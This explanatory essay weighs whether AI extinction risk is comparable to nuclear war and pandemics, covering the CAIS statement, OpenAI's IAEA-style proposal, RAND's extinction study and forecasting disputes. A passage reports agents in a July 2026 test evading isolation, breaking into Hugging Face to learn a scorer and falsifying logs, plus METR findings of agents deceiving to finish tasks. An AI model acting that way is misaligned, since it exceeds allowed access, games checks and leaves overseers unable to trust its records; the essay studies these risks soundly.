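# Is AI risk comparable to nuclear weapons and pandemics? The dispute over false equivalence

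## What was compared in 2023, and what would make the comparison false?

Since 2023, many AI researchers, company heads and officials have compared the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to those of nuclear war and pandemics. They mostly mean future systems, especially superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that someone could use one to cause a catastrophe. Some think the outcome could be human extinction. Nuclear war and pandemics are natural comparisons because governments already take responsibility for dealing with both, and because nuclear technology is subject to treaties and international inspections.

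Critics call the comparison a false equivalence, meaning that it treats two things as equal because they share a feature and ignores differences that matter to the conclusion. They point out that states built the bomb while companies build AI, and that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. They add that no AI catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so there is no record from which to estimate the odds of one. These points are all true, but whether they refute the comparison depends on what it was used to claim, and in May 2023 people used it to claim several different things.

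### The sentence and the headline

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by that day. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, head the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Some signatories knew nuclear risks well, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has spent decades modelling nuclear winter.

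CAIS said on the same page that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to open up that discussion and show experts how many of their peers shared the worry. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can hold publicly without seeming extreme. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* soon pointed out that, in such a short statement, the signatories had not said what the risks were or how severe they thought them.

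The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was less careful than the statement itself: "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only to rank AI risk "alongside" nuclear war as a priority, but the headline describes the two risks as similar in size. Hendrycks's remarks in the release are closer to the statement. He asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risk, and cited pandemics as a danger that the public had ignored before COVID-19.

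The Center for AI Safety described the coalition, in the release and again a week later in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, as "establishing" extinction risk from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A list of signatures can establish that many experts are worried, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

Reporters mostly read the statement as comparing the size of the risks. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* said that, according to the signatories, AI was as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war. TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* said that the statement "bluntly equates" the dangers. The statement's grammar does not support Vice's reading. It applies the word "extinction" only to AI and calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", so someone who expected many people to survive a nuclear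 war could sign it without contradiction. Still, anyone who had seen the headline first had good reason to read the statement as Vice did.

### "Something like an IAEA"

Eight days before the CAIS statement, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology, sets safety standards for it and helps states cooperate. It also uses measurements, seals, cameras and inspections, known as safeguards, to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

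The new body would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and how they secured them. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would continue without licences or audits. The three considered the risks of 2023's AI "commensurate with other Internet technologies", so they were comparing nuclear technology only with systems that did not yet exist.

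They also left nuclear weapons out of the comparison. They argued that when a technology might pose an existential risk, people must act before it does damage, and they gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as examples. The objection that AI is not a bomb therefore misses their argument, but only partly, since the IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites precisely because their material can end up in bombs.

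Altman repeated the idea at a summit in February 2026, saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA", as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organisation able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, this time without naming the IAEA. In October Altman reportedly described to staff several ways to govern superintelligence. He favoured an IAEA-like regulator and opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop all the others, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Information*. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The 2023 post had given the job of checking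 compliance to the new agency, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would check these limits, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Priority, magnitude and template

Someone who puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war may be claiming any of the following:

- *The priority claim:* AI extinction risk deserves the same order of public attention as pandemics and nuclear war.
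- *The magnitude claim:* AI risk is about as large as those two, in likelihood or severity.
- *The template claim:* institutions built for nuclear technology can serve as models for governing AI.

The CAIS sentence is a priority claim, and the CAIS headline is a magnitude claim. OpenAI's post is mainly a template claim, but it also goes further than the magnitude claim, because OpenAI expected superintelligence to have "power beyond any technology yet created".

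An objection can refute one of these claims without affecting another. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If extinction from AI is not urgent, the priority claim fails, but the template claim is unaffected because Altman and his co-authors said only that the world would need their agency "eventually".

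Priority and magnitude are harder to keep apart, since the size of a danger is one reason, though not the only one, for giving it priority. Suppose two risks would kill the same number of people, but Risk A has a 10 in 1,000 chance of happening this century and Risk B a 2 in 1,000 chance, so A is five times as large. Governments have worked on A for decades, and another billion dollars would reduce its chance only to 9.9 in 1,000. The same billion would reduce the chance of B, which has been neglected, to 1.5 in 1,000. The money would therefore prevent five times as much expected harm if spent on B (a cut of 0.5 in 1,000 against 0.1). So somebody could reject the magnitude claim for AI and keep the priority claim. But the priority claim still requires some minimum magnitude. If the chance of B were one in a billion, no sum spent on it could achieve much, and it wouldn't belong on a list of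 global priorities.

### Which differences count

An argument from analogy reasons that if two things are alike in some known respects and one of them has a further feature, the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why such an argument can't be judged by counting likenesses and differences, and one of its examples, from English and Scottish law, shows how to judge it instead.

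In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable for a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the firm could foresee that carelessness would harm someone and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The manufacturer's duty depended on the customer being unable to examine the product, so this difference mattered even though a crane is at least as similar to a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is.

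A difference matters only if it bears on the conclusion someone draws from the comparison. Engineers design nuclear weapons to destroy, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. That difference does not weaken the priority claim, because a natural pandemic has no purpose at all and few people think it deserves less attention on that account. The template claim is seriously weakened by a different fact, which is that uranium is a physical material, while a trained AI model consists of model weights, numbers that anyone with a copy can run. IAEA safeguards work by keeping account of a material, and nobody can keep account of a file in the same way, so inspectors would have to find something else to count.

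An analogy is easier to defend when it has less to prove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the point is often just to get people to take an idea seriously. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have living creatures. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found the argument suggestive because it concluded so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The CAIS sentence could likewise be called suggestive because it concludes little, or rejected because too little is known. The headline concludes far more from the same limited knowledge.

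Logically Fallacious' *False Equivalence*, an entry in an online catalogue of fallacies, warns that people often mistake others' analogies for claims of equivalence. Vice's report is a fair example. Some critics, though, have objected to actual claims of equivalence. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, which it calls a "misleadingly simple analogy". It instead compares AI to nuclear winter, with slow and uncertain cascades through global systems. That difference affects what a government should prepare for, but it does not obviously make the danger smaller, since a nuclear winter might kill more people than the explosions.

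### Uses that need less likeness

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that many of scholars' reasons for studying nuclear history remain valid despite the charge of false equivalence. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web by keyword for works in English, then checked reference lists for more. She kept works that mainly sought insight into AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only sought to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. That left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address.

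| Problem area | Nuclear history in use | One lesson that scholars draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and governance of transformative technologies | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Secrecy fails, so developers cannot leave safety work until last |
| International security risks and strategy | Deterrence and the Cold War | Rival powers might deter one another from a dash for superintelligence |
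| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Software is hard to verify, so govern the chips |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulators and liability law | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a fixed threshold |

The selection rule favours people who found something to learn from nuclear history, even if only what to avoid. Someone who thinks it has no bearing on AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. The 43 works are good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but this bias makes them poor evidence of how well it holds.

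Hatz acknowledges the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics say that AI is general-purpose, its software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and that development is fast and hard to predict. They also say there is no agreement about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some object to an IAEA for AI because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's use does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between powers, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

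The reply works when the comparison is used to learn from failure. After the Second World War, the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a RAND study that Hatz reviews. The RAND researchers infer that a plan which locks in one country's lead in AI will not look fair to its rivals either. That inference requires only that states still resent a rival's permanent advantage, not that AI resembles uranium.

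A comparison needs to establish even less if it is only meant to widen the options under consideration. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control of atomic energy, and in the following years governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the technology. This is enough to show that an equally far-reaching proposal for AI is not absurd, but it is no evidence that one would succeed, and the plans of the 1940s did not. Borrowing concepts also carries a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, in the history of science, a misleading analogy can become entrenched as researchers start to build their data around it.

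The reply does little to support the template claim, since Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" in her review stress the model's limits. It does nothing to support the magnitude claim. An analogy can supply useful concepts and warnings and still be wrong about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how many people would die, which are questions of fact. The 43 works don't support the magnitude claim either, because Hatz finds that their stated reason for using nuclear history is often that AI could do harm on that scale, which assumes the size of the danger before the comparison begins.

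## Can a catastrophe that has never happened be ranked beside ones that have?

Pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed people in large numbers, but AI has not. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's population, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

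The lack of a past AI catastrophe could matter because a danger that is already here needs attention sooner, which bears mostly on the priority claim, or because nobody can measure a danger that has never struck, which bears mostly on the magnitude claim.

### Urgency in 2023 and in 2026

In their May 2023 reply to the CAIS statement, Lazar and colleagues wrote that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They asked whether the signatories thought existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads who signed should have shut their data centres and handed everything to governments. They concluded that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They therefore argued that governments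 should give more weight to harms AI was already causing or was sure to cause, such as greater inequality, and build institutions that could also deal with later dangers.

Defenders of the statement answered that urgency also depends on how long preparation takes. If reliable controls take twenty years to develop and the danger is fifteen years away, the work should have started five years ago. They added that a company that shut down alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, so staying open does not show that its leaders think the danger is remote.

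I find the point about preparation time persuasive in principle, and pandemics illustrate it.

The World Health Organization had ended its COVID-19 emergency earlier that month, but the world still needed to prepare for the next outbreak. The argument works for AI only if preparation takes that long and people can usefully begin before they know what the dangerous system will look like.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, expects plenty of warning before AI could cause human extinction. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to power stations. People could intervene at each large step towards such an economy. The essay also argues that governments have limited money and attention. They spend little on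 deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could end the species, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. The essay grants that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but denies that extinction from AI belongs alongside nuclear war and pandemics as a priority.

Both essays rest partly on how distant the danger looked in 2023, and that has changed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. On METR's original tasks, the leading models' horizon doubled every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)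 reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* had still argued that language models showed "no signs" of their earlier exponential improvement.

The trend is more certain than the horizons measured for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold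 increases.

METR's tasks are also mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. So the scientific advance that Lazar and colleagues thought necessary may still be missing. But it has become much harder to assume that everyone close to the technology thinks the danger is far off. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

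### What it would take to kill everyone

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician on a RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to refute this hypothesis in three ways.

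Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

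Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave none. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure what an AI would contribute.

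The team thinks none of the three could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. The last requirement reflects the dependence on human labour that Richards and colleagues describe. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

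In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI would not have to begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. The Observatory also doubts that three researchers can list the methods open to something far more intelligent than they are.

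This is a fair criticism of the study's scope. RAND tested direct routes to extinction, and its result provides little evidence about how easily an AI could take power. But the Rotterdam example assumes much of what is in dispute, since the German army already had soldiers to occupy the country and a state to supply them. And if humans cannot predict an AI's methods, no study could count against the threat, which makes it harder to rank beside others.

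The RAND findings also weaken the contrast between nuclear war and pandemics as real dangers and AI as a speculative one. Nuclear war and pandemics have killed people, but neither has caused human extinction, and according to RAND's analysis, nuclear war probably could not. Anyone who rejects the possibility of extinction from AI because it has never happened must also reject extinction from pandemics or nuclear war. Those two would still be priorities, because they can kill millions of people without causing extinction.

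### What the July 2026 incident adds

AI does have a short record of failures of control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records, on a small scale.

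The incident partly met two of RAND's four requirements, since it involved limited deception and limited access to outside computer systems. The investigators did not find an aim of harming people, and the agents ran on machines that people maintained. A month earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

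The break-in is good evidence that many agents can cooperate against their developer's intentions without being told to. It also weakens the hope that checkpoints will be easy to use, since people can act on a warning only if they see it in time and can trust the records. It is poor evidence about extinction, because nobody knows how often such a failure would grow into a catastrophe.

### A catastrophe without a date

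In a CISAC essay of February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack proposed comparing AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden disaster. They trace the image of AI as a sudden nuclear strike to the early Cold War and warn that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. They see cascading harm already under way as AI-powered disinformation spreads distrust and social media algorithms increase polarisation.

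Others have described how such harm might become irreversible. The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* describes a paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on "accumulative" risk, in which small harms wear down a society's resilience until some critical event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a sudden takeover, but says the hypothesis needs more support. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes people gradually losing their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own aims, as AI comes to shape every option they have. He says there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when they lose it.

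If AI does its harm gradually, waiting for an unmistakable disaster would be a mistake, because there may never be one. But the nuclear-winter comparison makes the danger more tangible partly by including harms short of extinction, such as polarisation and a gradual loss of agency. Evidence for those harms cannot substitute for evidence that everyone might die.

### Odds without a record

People usually estimate a risk from its base rate, meaning how often the event has occurred in comparable cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the accident rate of similar drivers, who form the reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none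 of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a giant asteroid. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There have been small AI incidents, such as the one in July 2026, but there is no known relation between their size and their frequency, and no physical theory of what a large one would do. Nuclear war and pandemics fall somewhere in between, because scientists understand fallout and infection fairly well but cannot use physics to predict whether a government will launch its missiles or a laboratory will release a virus.

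Years without an event can establish little about whether it will happen later. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has occurred in *n* trials. The formula comes from treating every possible rate as equally likely at the start, then updating on the record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or about 1.2%, for the coming year. Each further year without use would lower the estimate slightly. Allowing for that, the chance of at least one use by the end of 2100 is 74/156, or about 47%.

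"Use" could mean a single small bomb or the whole world's arsenal. Turning the 47% chance of use into a chance of extinction requires knowing how often using a nuclear weapon would lead to everyone's death. The chance of extinction is about 0.5% if that happens once in 100 cases, and about 0.0005% if it happens once in 100,000. The 81 years without nuclear war can't be used to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

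Applying the rule directly to extinction does not help. Nuclear war has caused no extinctions in 81 years either, so the rule again gives 1.2% a year, although extinction must be less likely than the use of a single bomb. Counting the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has survived gives about 1 in 300,000 a year for extinction from any cause. For AI, counting from the field's founding workshop in 1956 gives 1 in 72 a year, and from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 1 in 6. The rule gives the newest technology the highest estimate simply because it has the shortest record.

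More careful choices of reference class still produce a wide range of estimates. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combined several and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. For AI gaining control over the resources that people now control, the range was 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff regards this as a non-speculative reason for concern, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying is far from negligible. But the highest extinction estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the range is too wide to show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

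### What forecasters said

Without a base rate, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections, spent several months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the tournament's report, gives the corresponding medians for nuclear war as 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among specialists, and for engineered pathogens as 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among specialists.

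Both groups therefore ranked AI first, which goes further than the CAIS headline. The superforecasters' ranking is more informative because the same people judged all three dangers, whereas the specialists' medians come from experts in different fields. Despite the agreement on rank, forecasters disagreed widely about the size of the risks. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

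Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the superforecasters, arguing that trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists. Later results weakened the case for that preference on AI questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, while AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and their views on extinction.

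Forecasts of AI progress have continued to need quick revision. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves are not necessarily underestimating how likely it is to kill everyone.

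Even an excellent forecasting record would not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have a nearly perfect record.

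By 2026 the published guesses ranged even more widely. Axios lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Hinton, who called all such numbers a "wild guess". The AI researcher Yann LeCun thought AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

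### Acting without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to address the risk, through policies that are useful across a range of estimates, including a negligible one, but they oppose restricting AI development. One reader commented beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Even without stating a probability, a government that does nothing is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were small.

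Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what the number should measure. Asteroid forecasts can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, and climate forecasts can assume business as usual. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters who agree about the technology may still give very different odds because they expect different amounts of safety work.

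Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. A state that limits what people may build owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not such a reason. This is a serious argument against burdensome restrictions, but it concerns what governments may justifiably do, not how large the danger is.

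No estimate of extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease would meet that standard either. Governments have never needed one, because they can justify disarmament talks and vaccine stockpiles by pointing to the people bombs and diseases have already killed. Anyone asking for comparable effort on AI has to rely much more on arguments about what future systems could do, and on incidents in which nobody died.

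## Does it matter that companies, not states, build AI?

Every nuclear weapon has belonged to a state. The US government built the first ones through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme during the Second World War. Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, comes from companies that compete for customers and sell to the public. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) concludes that governments had lost their chance to monopolise the technology, because the main actors, the investment and the intellectual property were all private.

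Critics infer that policies designed for nuclear weapons will not work on AI, because companies build it. They may be right, but this is an objection to the template claim, that nuclear institutions can serve as models for governing AI. It doesn't affect the priority claim in the CAIS statement, which lists AI alongside both pandemics and nuclear war. No state controls natural pathogens, so a lack of state control is no reason to take AI off that list.

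Ownership matters to the template claim because governments that negotiate over warheads own them, whereas a government that signed a treaty on frontier AI would have to impose it on companies at home. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first. They think the same is true of nuclear weapons, so they see this as a similarity between the two.

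### Where civil use ends

Klyman and Piliero also argue that civil and military uses can be separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States can therefore help other countries generate nuclear power on condition that they do neither, and it pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 of them. By contrast, an AI model that helps chemists synthesise a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Companies add guardrails, but people can remove them cheaply by training the model a little further.

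Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from spent fuel to make new fuel for its power stations. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, which is why Iran's enrichment programme caused so much alarm even though Iran called it peaceful. Still, uranium has to pass through recognisable stages before it can be used in a bomb, and other governments can object at each one. Misuse of AI can be harder to recognise, because someone who wants a medicine and someone who wants a poison may ask a model nearly the same question.

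Klyman and Piliero think governments can still act. States that cannot contain a technology can agree on how to use it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 addresses the worry about private ownership more directly, because it makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. The United States is therefore internationally responsible for SpaceX's rocket launches. SpaceX now also builds frontier AI, and a treaty could make the United States responsible for that too.

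### Rules for each use, or for the model itself

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn extend the general-purpose objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, while the most common uses of AI will probably be commercial. They add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon immediately transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually as it improves. They accept that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but reply that having more people with physics doctorates would too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons.

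They would rather upgrade the bodies that already govern particular uses of AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

Regulating by sector makes sense for most AI. A lending model and a diagnostic tool do different kinds of damage, and bank and hospital regulators understand that damage better than a nuclear-style inspectorate would. But OpenAI's 2023 proposal concerned superintelligence and already exempted such systems. Horowitz and Kahn grant that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, as a first bomb does, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

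Sector-specific rules also apply only once someone uses a model in that sector. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so rules for banks or hospitals would not have covered them. The comparison with doctorates also fails here, because a developer can make 700 copies of an agent in an afternoon and lose track of what they are doing, while a university cannot do this with physicists.

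The sector approach can be just as strict. The Food and Drug Administration makes companies show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. A regulator that treated frontier models the same way would have the power to keep them off the market, which is much of what OpenAI wanted from its proposed agency.

### One person's decision

The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this "sole authority" with that of people such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have tried to reduce this danger in the nuclear case by proposing limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons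 first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision.

The comparison misleads about how the harm occurs. A president who orders a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company releases a product, and the harm comes later, when other people use it, for example, to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

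Requiring a second person to approve a model's release would restrain the chief executive but not the millions of people who then use it. However, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, whereas a president cannot recall a missile in flight. The company loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then keep a copy. The nuclear comparison therefore overstates how final a release is when the company keeps the weights private, and is more accurate when it publishes them.

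Gibbons's account of downstream harm covers misuse but not the July break-in, which nobody ordered. A rule about who may approve a release would not have prevented the break-in.

### Selling chips to China

In 2026 two company heads argued in nuclear terms about US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. After intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration allowed the chip designer to sell China its H200, a powerful older-generation chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

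At Davos in January, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, attacked the decision. He said the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips and that the sales had "incredible national security implications", Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. He likened them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

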